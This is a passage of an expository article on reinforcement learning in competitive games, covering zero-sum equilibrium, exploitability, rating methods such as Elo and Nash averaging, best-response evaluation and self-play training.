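# Competitive games as testbeds for reinforcement learning: zero-sum play, self-play and robust strategies

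## Two-player zero-sum games, equilibrium and exploitability

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to earn more. Researchers have long trained and tested these agents in competitive games such as chess, Go and poker, where one side's gain is the other's loss. The agents usually learn through self-play, in which they play against copies of themselves. Self-play has produced programs that beat the best human players, but also programs that lose badly to an opponent built to find their weaknesses. Defining precisely what it means to play well or have a weakness requires some game theory, most of which was developed between 1928 and 1951.

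### Games, policies and learning

A game consists of players, the actions available to each player in each situation, rules for what happens next (including any dice or cards), and a payoff to each player at the end. In a zero-sum game, the payoffs always add up to zero. A policy, which game theorists usually call a strategy, gives the probability of each action in every situation a player can face. A deterministic policy assigns all the probability to a single action in each situation.

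Let $J(\pi_1, \pi_2)$ be player 1's expected payoff, meaning the average over a very long run of games, when player 1 uses policy $\pi_1$ and player 2 uses $\pi_2$. In a two-player zero-sum game, player 2's expected payoff is $-J(\pi_1, \pi_2)$, so player 1 tries to maximize $J$ and player 2 tries to minimize it.

*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes the learning problem in the same terms. At each step the agent receives an observation, draws an action from its policy and gets a reward. Its goal is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward. In a board game the reward is often zero until the last move, and then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss.

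Many game-playing agents learn by a policy gradient method. Here the policy is a neural network with adjustable parameters $\theta$. A small change in $\theta$ shifts the probabilities of the actions and so the expected reward, and the gradient is the direction of change that raises the expected reward fastest. The agent estimates it from games it has played. After a game with final reward $R$, the simplest version makes the update

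$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \, R \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t),$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the situation and the action at step $t$, and $\eta$ is a small step size. In words: make every action from a won game slightly more likely, and every action from a lost game slightly less likely. One game teaches very little, since good moves turn up in lost games too, but over a great many games the errors average out. This crude-looking rule can go a long way. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, used plain policy-gradient self-play on a real-time strategy game, with winning or losing as the only reward. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, their agent beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

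### The minimax theorem

Rock-paper-scissors is a small game that illustrates most of the theory. Rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock. The table gives the payoff to the player who chooses the row.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 |

Suppose player 1 must announce a policy before player 2 chooses a reply. If the policy is deterministic, player 2 can beat whatever throw player 1 announces, so player 1 gets −1. If player 2 has to announce a deterministic policy first, player 1 gets +1. If the players can announce probabilities instead, player 1 can assign one third to each throw, and every reply then earns player 2 exactly 0 on average. The same holds with the roles reversed, so it no longer matters who announces first.

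Von Neumann (1928), in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele*, proved that this happens in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many deterministic policies:

$$\max_{\pi_1} \min_{\pi_2} J(\pi_1, \pi_2) = \min_{\pi_2} \max_{\pi_1} J(\pi_1, \pi_2) = v.$$

The number $v$ is the value of the game. The left side is the highest average payoff player 1 can guarantee when player 2 knows player 1's policy, but not the outcomes of its random draws, and plays the best response. The middle expression is the lowest average payoff to which player 2 can limit player 1. Since the two are equal, player 1 has a policy that earns at least $v$ on average against any opponent, and player 2 has one that concedes at most $v$ on average, so neither needs to predict what the other will do.

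The guarantee applies to the average payoff, so a minimax player can still lose individual games. The value $v$ need not be zero, because the rules may favour one seat. A player who takes both seats equally often, with a minimax policy in each, will break even or better in the long run.

A computer can find such policies for a small game directly by linear programming, a standard technique for optimising under linear constraints. But many games of practical interest are far too large for that, as Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues point out in *Policy Space Response Oracles*, so researchers turn to learning.

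### Equilibrium, and why it is special here

A best response to a policy earns the highest possible payoff against it. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies that are best responses to each other, so neither player can gain by changing only their own policy. Nash (1951) proved in *Non-Cooperative Games* that every finite game has an equilibrium, for any number of players and any payoffs. In two-player zero-sum games, the equilibria are exactly the pairs of minimax policies.

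A game may have many equilibria, which raises an awkward question. If two players each work out an equilibrium separately, and pick different ones, what happens when they meet? In a two-player zero-sum game, nothing bad. Let $(a, b)$ and $(c, d)$ both be equilibria, with player 1's policy written first. Then

$$J(a,b) \ge J(c,b) \ge J(c,d).$$

The first inequality holds because $a$ is a best response to $b$. The second holds because $d$ is a best response to $c$, and player 2 wants $J$ to be low. Exchanging the two equilibria in this argument gives $J(c,d) \ge J(a,d) \ge J(a,b)$, so all four values are equal. Since $c$ earns as much against $b$ as $a$ does, $c$ is a best response to $b$. Since $b$ limits $c$ to the same payoff as $d$ does, $b$ is a best response to $c$. The pair $(c, b)$ is therefore also an equilibrium.

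Nash called this property interchangeability. It matters in practice because one can train an agent in isolation, towards whichever equilibrium the training reaches, and the guarantee still holds against opponents trained separately.

The property fails once the players' interests partly coincide. In one of Nash's examples, two players each choose between two actions. Both get 1 if their choices match and lose 10 if they don't. Both choosing the first action is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing the second. But if one player follows the first equilibrium and the other follows the second, both lose 10. In a third equilibrium, both toss a coin and get −4.5 on average. The equilibria therefore also have different payoffs. Nash (1950) had already noted in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* that this cannot happen in a two-player zero-sum game.

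Adding a third player causes similar problems even when the payoffs sum to zero. Brown and Sandholm (2019), who built the six-player poker program Pluribus, illustrate this with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. Suppose three players choose positions on a clock face. One computes the equilibrium 12-4-8 and stands at 12, while another computes 1-5-9 and stands at 1. These two end up close together, even though each is following an equilibrium policy. Facebook AI concluded that in games with more than two players, a player can lose while playing an exact equilibrium.

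Self-play can still be useful outside the two-player zero-sum case. Pluribus learned by self-play and beat elite professionals at six-player poker, although no theorem guaranteed that it would. Brown and Sandholm aimed to beat strong humans because no solution concept provided a convincing goal.

### Exploitability

Few trained agents reach an exact equilibrium, so researchers need a measure of how far off they are. Exploitability is how much a worst-case opponent wins on average against a policy, relative to the value of the game. Take a pair of policies $(\pi_1, \pi_2)$, one for each seat. Against $\pi_2$, a best response in seat 1 earns $\max_{\pi_1'} J(\pi_1', \pi_2)$, which exceeds the value by $\max_{\pi_1'} J(\pi_1', \pi_2) - v$. Against $\pi_1$, a best response in seat 2 pushes player 1 below the value by $v - \min_{\pi_2'} J(\pi_1, \pi_2')$. Average the two gains, and $v$ cancels:

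$$\text{expl}(\pi_1, \pi_2) = \frac{\max_{\pi_1'} J(\pi_1', \pi_2) - \min_{\pi_2'} J(\pi_1, \pi_2')}{2}.$$

*Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) uses this form and interprets it as the expected return of a best-responding opponent who plays half the games in each seat. The quantity is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the pair is a Nash equilibrium. Because the value of the game cancels, it isn't needed for the computation. Some authors skip the division by two, and Bighashdel and colleagues note that the plain sum, NashConv, is often called exploitability. Readers comparing numbers across papers should check which definition each paper uses.

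Exploitability is easy to calculate in rock-paper-scissors because the game is symmetric and has value 0. If an agent uses the same policy in both seats, its exploitability is the expected payoff of the best response to that policy.

An agent that always plays rock loses to paper every time, so its exploitability is 1 per game, the worst possible. If an agent instead plays rock 50% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 20%, an opponent who always plays paper wins 50% of games and loses 20%, for an average of 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Always playing rock would earn 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, and always playing scissors 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. Paper is therefore the best response, and the agent's exploitability is 0.3. Mixing the three throws cannot do better than the best of them, and in general there is always a deterministic best response to a fixed policy. Against an agent that plays each throw one third of the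 time, every reply earns 0, so the exploitability is 0.

Finding a best response is, in principle, an ordinary learning problem. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, stress that once one player's policy is fixed, that player becomes part of the environment, and a single agent can learn to maximize its reward there. In games as large as Go or full-scale poker, researchers cannot compute the best response exactly and have to approximate it.

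### Being safe and winning a lot

A policy with zero exploitability is safe, but it does not necessarily win much. Against the 50/30/20 player, always playing paper wins 0.3 per game on average. The uniform mix averages zero because every throw does equally well against it, so the opponent loses nothing by being biased.

Always playing paper is risky, because an opponent who notices can switch to scissors and win every game. A compromise is to start from the uniform mix and move ten percentage points from scissors to paper. On average, this policy earns 0.05 per game against the 50/30/20 player and loses at most 0.1 per game against any opponent. Moving more probability from scissors to paper increases both the profit against this player and the worst-case loss.

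Darse Billings ran a contest for programs that play long matches of rock-paper-scissors. In *RoShamBo Programming Competition*, Billings (1999) refused to accept the uniform mix as an entry and told people they should not want to submit it, because it was "guaranteed to finish in the middle of the pack". He distinguished optimal play, which cannot lose on average, from maximal play, which takes a risk to profit from an opponent's mistakes.

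Two decades later, in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors*, Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023) took 43 programs from Billings's contests and measured both their average scores and their worst losses to a single opponent, over matches of 1,000 throws. Against an opponent drawn at random from the set, the uniform mix averaged 0 and always playing rock averaged −610. The best program, Greenberg, averaged +288, and its worst average result against any other program was a loss of less than 4.

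Greenberg does this by adapting. It extends an earlier winner, Iocaine Powder, which runs several predictors of the opponent's next throw, works out replies to each prediction and to the opponent's likely counter-replies, and plays whichever strategy would have done best so far. Random guessing is one of its options. Other programs had larger worst-case losses. PhasenBott averaged +232 but lost 112 to its worst opponent in the set, while Shofar averaged only +152 and lost at most 17. A purpose-built opponent could win by more than any of the 43 known programs did, so even Greenberg's figure is only a lower bound on its exploitability.

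Equilibrium policies usually win more against weak opponents than they do in rock-paper-scissors. In richer games many actions are plain mistakes, and an opponent who makes them loses to an equilibrium policy even if that policy does not try to exploit them. Rudolph and colleagues add that in complex games, policies with low but positive exploitability also tend to win reliably in practice. But a policy at or near equilibrium can still win much less than a best response would. Timbers and colleagues trained an agent with a common reinforcement learning algorithm on Leduc poker, a toy version of poker with six cards. A near-equilibrium program won 0.72 per game against this agent, while a best response would have won about 2.4, averaged over the two seats.

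### Perfect and imperfect information

In a game of perfect information, such as chess or Go, the players move one at a time and each can see everything that has happened. In a game of imperfect information, a player lacks some information the other has, as in poker, or both players move at once, as in rock-paper-scissors.

With perfect information, players don't need to randomise. In a finite game, one can work backwards from the end, choosing the best action at the last move, then the best action at the move before given what will follow, and so on to the start. This produces a deterministic policy that is safe even if the opponent knows it. The method fails with hidden information, because the opponent's best reply depends on what the player would have done in situations that the opponent cannot tell apart.

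A game much smaller than poker can serve as an example. Each player puts one chip in the pot. Player 1 draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low and keeps it hidden. Player 1 may then bet one more chip or stop. If player 1 bets, player 2 may fold, which gives player 1 the pot, or call by adding one chip. If player 1 stops or player 2 calls, player 1 wins the pot with a high card and player 2 wins it if the card is low.

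If player 1 bets only with a high card, player 2 learns to fold to every bet, and player 1 breaks even on average. The same happens if player 1 bets with every card, because player 2 then always calls. No deterministic policy guarantees player 1 more than breaking even. If player 1 instead always bets with a high card and bluffs with a low card one third of the time, it wins an average of one third of a chip per game, whether player 2 calls or folds. Player 2 can hold player 1 to that amount by randomly calling two thirds of bets, so the value of the game is one third. If the card is dealt face up, the value falls to zero and neither player needs to randomize.

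The same difference causes problems for methods that plan by looking ahead. Brown and Sandholm describe a version of rock-paper-scissors in which player 1 throws first but keeps the throw hidden until player 2 has chosen. If player 1 looks one move ahead and assumes player 2 will play the uniform mix, rock, paper and scissors all appear to be worth 0, so always playing rock looks as good as any other strategy. But always playing rock is worth −1 once player 2 adjusts and always plays paper.

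## Why competitive games are used as tests, and how agents are scored

### The case for games

Competitive games can test AI systems without a judge because the rules determine who wins. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) make this their main argument for a platform on which language models play chess, poker and the party game Werewolf against each other. They argue that fixed sets of questions become less useful as models approach full marks and as the questions leak into training data. Human or AI judges can score fresh questions, but they apply uneven standards and tend to favour long or flattering answers.

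A game also gets harder as the opponent gets better. A set of questions has a fixed difficulty, but a tournament between the latest agents is about as hard as those agents can make it, so the agents' scores don't all rise towards 100%.

Games also take little computation to simulate. Straka and colleagues wrote a simulator for Generals.io that advances 42.8 million game turns per second on one graphics processor when the players move at random. The online game runs at two turns per second, so one second of simulation covers about eight months of continuous play. Learning by trial and error takes an enormous number of trials, and few tasks outside games allow so many with so little computation.

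Chess, Go and poker have large communities of serious players, with rankings and champions. Researchers can therefore compare an agent with the best that people have managed over decades or centuries of play.

Another advantage of two-player zero-sum games is that minimax play defines an optimum, so researchers can ask how far an agent is from perfect play as well as how it compares with other agents. For a task such as writing an essay or running a company, nobody can say what a perfect score would be.

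### What games leave out

The rules of a game are exact and known in advance, so a programmer can build an exact simulator for the agent to train in. This isn't possible for most real problems. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), who built a superhuman program for the board game Stratego, say in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* that their methods put practical AI within reach for problems "for which fast, accurate simulators can be constructed". Many problems don't meet that condition. Straka and colleagues could check their simulator by replaying 10,000 ranked games and confirming that it matched the official game on every square at every turn. Nobody can check a simulator of a financial market or a negotiation that way, and an agent trained in an inaccurate simulator may learn to rely on the simulator's errors.

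Two-player zero-sum games also leave out shared interests. Neither player can gain from trust, compromise or honest communication, since whatever helps one hurts the other. Most human interactions mix conflict with shared interests. Werewolf partly avoids this limitation, because its eight players are split into two hidden teams and have to persuade each other in conversation. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues list negotiation and cooperation between players with mixed motives among the abilities that future games on their platform should test.

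The most serious doubt is whether skill at games transfers to anything else. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues say the abilities their games test apply directly to financial strategy, supply chains and disaster response. They don't test that claim, and in their results skill often fails to carry over even from one game to another. The table shows the ten models, all available in February 2026, that played both chess and two-player poker. The chess scale sets the weakest model to 0, and the poker column gives average winnings per 100 hands in big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets that open each hand).

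| Model | Chess rating | Poker winnings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1325 | −15.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 1297 | +5.5 |
| o3 | 1009 | +29.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 | +46.6 |
| Grok 4 | 773 | +27.1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 632 | −19.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 525 | −94.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 | +17.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 189 | +12.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 | −10.1 |

The best chess player lost money at poker, and two of the three weakest chess players made a profit. The rank correlation between the columns is about 0.16, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

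The chess scores also mix several abilities, including the ability to keep track of the board. The models received the position as text, without a list of legal moves. A model lost the game if it failed four times in a row to give a legal move. DeepSeek V3.2 needed more than five retries in a typical game, mostly in the later stages.

### From checkers to Generals.io

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) traces the use of games as AI benchmarks back to Claude Shannon's interest in chess around 1950. Arthur Samuel's checkers program, published in 1959, improved partly by playing against itself. TD-Gammon also learned through self-play and reached the level of strong human backgammon players in the early 1990s. Chinook took the man-machine world title in checkers in 1994, and Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Both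 relied mainly on search and expert knowledge.

Deep learning made self-play prominent again. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), AlphaGo beat human Go champions after learning from both expert games and self-play, AlphaGo Zero learned from self-play alone, and AlphaZero extended the method to chess and the Japanese game shogi. The three systems appeared between 2016 and 2018.

In poker, Polaris beat professionals in 2008 at two-player limit Texas hold'em, in which the rules fix the size of each bet, and Cepheus essentially solved that game in 2015 (Lisý and Bowling, 2016, *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*). Libratus beat champions at the no-limit version in 2017, using very large bets that top players did not use at the time, according to *AI Finds A Way* (2026). Pluribus followed at six-player poker in 2019.

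In 2019, AlphaStar rivalled top professionals at the video game StarCraft II, and OpenAI Five beat the world champions at Dota 2. DeepNash reached expert level at Stratego in 2022, and Cicero reached human level at Diplomacy, a seven-player negotiation game. Sokota and colleagues' program, Ataraxos, beat the most successful human Stratego player in 2025, and Straka and colleagues' agent did the same at Generals.io in 2026.

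### Elo ratings

A match compares two agents. To place many agents on one scale, researchers most often use the rating system that Arpad Elo devised for chess. Each player $i$ has a rating $r_i$, and the predicted probability that $i$ beats $j$ is

$$\hat p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(r_j - r_i)/400}}.$$

Only the difference between the ratings matters. Equal ratings give 50%, a lead of 200 points gives 76%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%. After each game, player $i$'s rating changes as follows:

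$$r_i \leftarrow r_i + K\,(S_{ij} - \hat p_{ij}).$$

Here $S_{ij}$ is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and usually ½ for a draw, and $K$ is a constant, often 16 or 32. With $K = 32$, beating an opponent rated 200 points higher adds 24 points, while beating one rated 200 points lower adds 8.

The choice of $K$ affects how much one can conclude from a rating. A rating reflects roughly the last $400/K$ games, so a higher $K$ gives more weight to recent form. Straka and colleagues recomputed the ratings of everyone who played ranked Generals.io over two months, using 173,776 games. Their agent came first at every setting, leading by 137 to 156 points. But the estimated chance that some other player had a rating at least as high was 0.3% with $K = 10$ and 25% with $K = 40$.

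Elo ratings remain popular outside chess. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) gives the example of Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where people compare answers from two language models and vote for the better one. A single number per player is easy to read, but it can only describe players who can be ranked from weakest to strongest. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, the formula implies that A beats C even more often.

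Suppose three policies form a ring in which A always beats B, B always beats C, and C always beats A, and each pair plays equally often. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) shows that Elo ratings settle, apart from random fluctuation, when each player's total predicted wins equal its total actual wins. Each policy in the ring wins one of its two matchups, so its predicted probabilities of beating the other two must add up to 1. If the ratings differed, the highest-rated policy's probabilities would add up to more than 1, so all three ratings must be equal. Elo then predicts a 50% chance of winning for each player in every match, although every result is certain.

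Milder versions occur among real programs. Balduzzi and colleagues fitted ratings to results from eight Go programs, including two versions of AlphaGo, one built around its value network (which estimates who is winning) and the other around its policy network (which suggests moves). These two versions and a third program, Zen, formed a ring. The table gives the win rate of the first-named program in each match.

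| Match | Actual | Elo | Extended Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value version v. policy version | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy version v. Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen v. value version | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo picks the wrong favourite in two of the three matches. The last column comes from an extension that Balduzzi and colleagues propose, multidimensional Elo. In its simplest form, each player gets two more numbers, $c_{i1}$ and $c_{i2}$, and the prediction becomes

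$$\hat p_{ij} = \sigma\big(r_i - r_j + c_{i1}c_{j2} - c_{i2}c_{j1}\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

with the ratings on a rescaled axis. One can picture each player's extra numbers as an arrow on a plane. The new term is positive when $j$'s arrow lies less than half a turn anticlockwise from $i$'s. With three arrows spaced evenly around a circle, each player has an advantage over the next, all the way round.

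### Copies, and ratings based on equilibrium

Elo ratings also depend on which other agents are in the pool, and the extra numbers don't fix this. If each winner in the ring instead wins 99% of the time and we add an exact copy of C, B beats two of its three opponents, while A beats only one. B then has the highest average result and A the lowest, although no policy has changed. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) notes that people can manipulate multidimensional Elo in the same way, by adding copies of agents.

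The poker results in *Game Arena* show a related effect without any copies. Grok 4 had the third-highest average winnings but a winning record in only three of its nine pairings. Its average came from large margins in favourable matchups, and it won 90% of its matches against GPT-5 mini, the weakest player. GPT-5 mini lost heavily overall but won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Replacing one or two models could change the order of the rest.

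Balduzzi and colleagues propose Nash averaging as a remedy. Let $p_{ij}$ be the measured probability that agent $i$ beats agent $j$, and let

$$A_{ij} = \log \frac{p_{ij}}{1 - p_{ij}}$$

be the log-odds, which are positive when $i$ is the favourite and negative when $j$ is. Now imagine a game between two people who each choose one agent from the pool, with $A_{ij}$ as the payoff to the first. Researchers call such a game, in which each move is the choice of a policy, a metagame. It is a zero-sum game, so it has a minimax policy: a set of probabilities $p^*$ for choosing agents that no other choice beats on average. Where several exist, Nash averaging takes the one that spreads its probability most evenly. The score of agent $i$ is its average result against that mixture:

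$$n_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, p^*_j.$$

In the ring, $p^*$ gives each agent one third, and all three score 0. When the copy of C is added, A and B keep one third each, C and its copy get one sixth each, and every agent still scores 0. If one agent is the favourite against all the others, it gets all the probability, and the others' scores are their log-odds against it. Weak agents then have no influence on the scores, however many there are.

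The method also works for agents and tasks, with one side of the metagame choosing an agent and the other choosing a task. Balduzzi and colleagues applied it to published scores of 20 agents, including a human, on 54 Atari video games, and the human tied for first place. They concluded that earlier reports of better-than-human performance arose because the test suite had too many games that suited the agents of the time.

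Nash averaging also has drawbacks. A very small change in the results can change a score sharply. In one three-agent example, a score fell from 0 to −1.5. Users can't choose which opponents or tasks matter most. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* adds that the method may judge agents on just a few tasks and ignore most of the data.

It also covers only two-player zero-sum comparisons. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to any number of players and any payoffs. It is motivated by Chatbot Arena, viewed as a three-player game between two models and whoever chooses the question. Anyone can submit the same question many times, so a developer could flood the site with questions that suit a particular model, but the repeats would not change a rating that ignores copies.

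Their method starts from a probability distribution $\sigma$ over combinations of choices, one for each player. This distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no player would gain, on average, by ignoring it and always making the same choice instead. The rating of a choice $a'$ for player $p$ is what that player would gain by switching to it permanently:

$$r_p(a') = \sum_a \sigma(a)\,\big[G_p(a', a_{-p}) - G_p(a)\big],$$

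where $G_p$ is the player's payoff and $a_{-p}$ stands for the other players' choices. At an equilibrium, no rating is above zero. Many equilibria usually exist, so the algorithm looks for the one that makes the highest rating as low as possible, fixes the ratings that reach this maximum, and repeats the process for the rest. Each step is a linear program. In a ring, every policy gets 0. If one policy beats all the others, it gets 0 and each of the others gets its payoff against that policy, which is negative.

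Neither of these equilibrium ratings predicts who will win a given match. That requires either extra numbers for each player, as in multidimensional Elo, or the full table of results.

Elo is more misleading at some levels of play than at others. Czarnecki and colleagues studied nine games and found that rings are most common at middling skill, where many styles compete, and rarer among very strong and very weak policies, a pattern they compare to a spinning top. They also prove that Go contains a ring of at least $2^{1000}$ policies, though these are weak and strange policies that people are unlikely to play. Elo ratings should therefore be more reliable among the strongest agents than in the middle of the field, but the attack on the superhuman Go program KataGo showed that there are exceptions even at the top.

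### Measuring exploitability

Every rating depends on which agents took part. Exploitability avoids this dependence by measuring how a policy performs against its strongest possible opponent, but measuring it requires finding that opponent.

In a small game, a computer can find the best response to a fixed policy exactly. It works backwards through the tree of possible games. At each of the opponent's decisions, it calculates how likely each hidden card is, given how the fixed policy plays, and picks the action with the highest average payoff.

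In the earlier game with one hidden high or low card, player 1 should bluff with a third of low cards. If player 1 instead bluffs with half of them, one bet in three comes from a low card. When player 2 calls, player 2 wins two chips a third of the time and loses two chips otherwise, an average loss of two thirds of a chip. Folding loses a whole chip, so calling is better. Against an opponent who always calls, player 1 earns an average of a quarter of a chip per game, compared with the game's value of a third. Bluffing with half of low cards therefore lowers player 1's worst-case average by a twelfth of a chip per game.

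Timbers and colleagues report that the exact calculation takes 30 microseconds for Leduc poker. It is barely feasible for two-player limit hold'em, which has about $10^{14}$ decision points, and infeasible for the no-limit game, which has about $10^{160}$. Rudolph and colleagues used exact calculation when they compared learning algorithms on five games.

For larger poker games, Lisý and Bowling developed a quick approximation called local best response. Their program can query the policy it is attacking. It starts by treating every pair of cards the opponent could hold as equally likely, which means all 1,326 possible pairs except those that include a card the program can see. After each action by the opponent, it updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule. For example, if the policy would raise 90% of the time with aces and 10% of the time with a weak hand, a raise multiplies the odds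 of aces over the weak hand by nine.

The program then looks one action ahead. For a bet of size $b$ it calculates

$$U(b) = f\,P + (1-f)\,\big[w\,(P + b) - (1-w)\,(c + b)\big],$$

where $P$ is the pot, $c$ is the amount it must add to stay in, $f$ is the probability that the opponent folds, and $w$ is the probability of winning if the opponent stays in. It assumes that after this bet nobody raises again. It compares the available bets with calling and folding, and chooses the best.

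Lisý and Bowling tested four programs from the Annual Computer Poker Competition, including the second- and third-placed entries of 2016. In matches between that year's top three, the winning margins were under 0.024 big blinds per hand. Local best response, the opponent used in the test, won more than 3.18 big blinds per hand against each of the four programs. All four would have lost less by folding every hand at the first opportunity, which loses 0.75 big blinds per hand.

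Most of the weakness came from how the programs simplified the game. To make it small enough to solve, they grouped similar hands and treated all hands in a group alike. Local best response won between 2.6 and 4.0 big blinds per hand even when it used almost only bet sizes that the programs had prepared for. The least exploitable of the four, Act1, had lost to Slumbot in the competition, so match results can be a poor guide to exploitability.

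Timbers and colleagues wanted a method that did not depend on knowledge of poker. They developed approximate best response, which trains a neural network to beat one frozen policy and combines it with a search through many possible continuations. The search samples hidden cards according to how likely they are given the frozen policy's play. In Leduc poker, the method found 93% of the exploitability of an agent trained by reinforcement learning, and in the bluffing game liar's dice it found 97%.

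They also trained their own AlphaZero agents for chess and Go, and then trained opponents against them. In Go, the opponent learned to win reliably no matter how much search AlphaZero used, though more search made the weakness slower to find. The opponent kept playing until the board was nearly full, and AlphaZero then passed, evaluating the position as a win. Human players would have removed the dead stones and given AlphaZero the win, but the computer rules counted those stones, so AlphaZero lost. In chess, the opponent learned to beat an agent trained for 50,000 updates, which is early in training, but never one trained for 100,000 or more. Each run took a day on 68 of Google's specialised chips.

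The chess result does not show that the later agents had no weaknesses. A trained opponent is only one possible opponent, so its winnings give only a lower bound on exploitability. If it wins 0.2 per game more than the value of the game, a best response wins at least that much, and perhaps much more. If it wins nothing, there may be no weakness, or the training may have failed to find one. Timbers and colleagues suspect that the training failed in chess, because an opponent that never wins gets no signal to learn from.

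Lisý and Bowling describe a poker program that used complete information about the cards but only four betting options. A true best response limited to the same four options is known to win 0.09 big blinds per hand against this program. Local best response, under the same limit, lost 0.54 big blinds per hand. When local best response could choose from many more bet sizes, it won 2.4.

How tight the bound is also depends on how well the method suits the policy being tested. Against a player who always calls, local best response found 99% of the possible winnings and approximate best response found 69%. Against a player who acts at random, the figures were 65% and 99%. Apart from sampling error, neither method can overstate exploitability, so a tester can run both and keep the higher figure.

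Exploitability can also fail to distinguish strong agents from weak ones in games like chess. A strong agent that loses to one very clever line of play and an agent that always resigns are both maximally exploitable, since a perfect opponent beats each every time. Timbers and colleagues therefore suggest also measuring how much training an opponent needs before it starts to beat the agent.

### Matches against human experts

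Human experts may also find an agent's weaknesses, and they search for them differently from a learning program. They know plans and traps that may never have come up in self-play. They can also form a theory about an agent's habits from a few games, whereas a trained program may need thousands.

A short match is weak evidence of which player is better, especially in games that involve luck or bluffing. If two players are equally strong, each has about a 19% chance of winning at least four games out of five. Sokota and colleagues chose a 20-game series partly because strong Stratego players have to randomise a great deal and the better player loses more often than in chess. Poker requires far more games. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues played every deal twice, with the players swapping seats and cards, to reduce the role of luck. Even so, after 180,000 hands, the 95% confidence interval for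 the winner's average gain ran from 40 to 54 big blinds per 100 hands.

A long match also gives the human time to adapt. This does not hurt an equilibrium policy, but a policy with a hidden weakness may win the first few games and then lose steadily once the opponent has found it. Sokota and colleagues gave their opponent, Pim Niemeijer, this chance by telling him that the program would not adapt to him and by spreading the games over three weeks so that he could prepare. They paid him $1,000 plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion, considered the arrangement a large handicap for the program, which still won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1.

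Adaptation makes the statistics harder to interpret. If draws are excluded and the games are treated as independent, two equally strong players would produce a result at least this favourable to the program less than 0.03% of the time. But as Sokota and colleagues acknowledge, the results are not independent when a player changes his approach from game to game.

Straka and colleagues tested their agent on a public ladder, where it played 1,147 rated games over two months and won 82.5% of them. The policy stayed the same throughout and anyone could watch the recorded games, so regular opponents could study it. It won 70% of its games against players rated 100 or higher on the site's scale, who were among the strongest on the ladder.

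Individual losses are weak evidence that an agent is flawed. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that DeepNash, the agent it introduced, lost a few games to much weaker programs. In most of its losses to one of them, Celsius1.1, the opponent had gambled by attacking early with a high-ranking piece. This gamble usually fails but occasionally works, even against an equilibrium policy.

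## How playing against oneself produces a training signal

### The self-play loop

In naive self-play, one network chooses the moves for both players. Training repeats four steps:

1. The network plays a full game against itself, drawing each move from its own move probabilities.
2. The program applies the rules to find the result. It records +1 for the winning seat and −1 for the losing seat, or 0 for both after a draw.
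3. It credits every move with the result of the seat that made it.
4. It applies the policy gradient update, which makes the winner's moves slightly more likely and the loser's slightly less likely, and starts the next game with the updated network.

Self-play needs no expert games or outside opponent. It can even start from a network that moves at random, because one of the two players usually wins, and the winner's moves are on average slightly better than the loser's. Programs such as AlphaGo Zero present the board from the viewpoint of the player to move, so what the network learns playing one side also applies to the other.

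### Why each seat needs its own objective

A learning program normally adjusts its network to raise the average return. In self-play, this fails if the average covers both players. Whatever one player wins, the other loses, so the average is zero however well the network plays. The gradient is therefore also zero, and the network would never change.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GAMESMITH*, train language models on simple two-player text games and deal with this by treating each seat in turn as the learner. The opponent is a frozen copy of the current network. It plays exactly as the learner does, but the gradient calculation treats its moves as a fixed part of the environment. If $\theta$ stands for the learner's parameters and $\bar\theta$ for the frozen copy's, the two objectives are

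$$J(\pi_\theta, \pi_{\bar\theta}) \ \text{ for seat 1}, \qquad -J(\pi_{\bar\theta}, \pi_\theta) \ \text{ for seat 2}.$$

The program computes the gradient of each with $\bar\theta$ held fixed, adds the two gradients, updates $\theta$, and copies the new values into $\bar\theta$.

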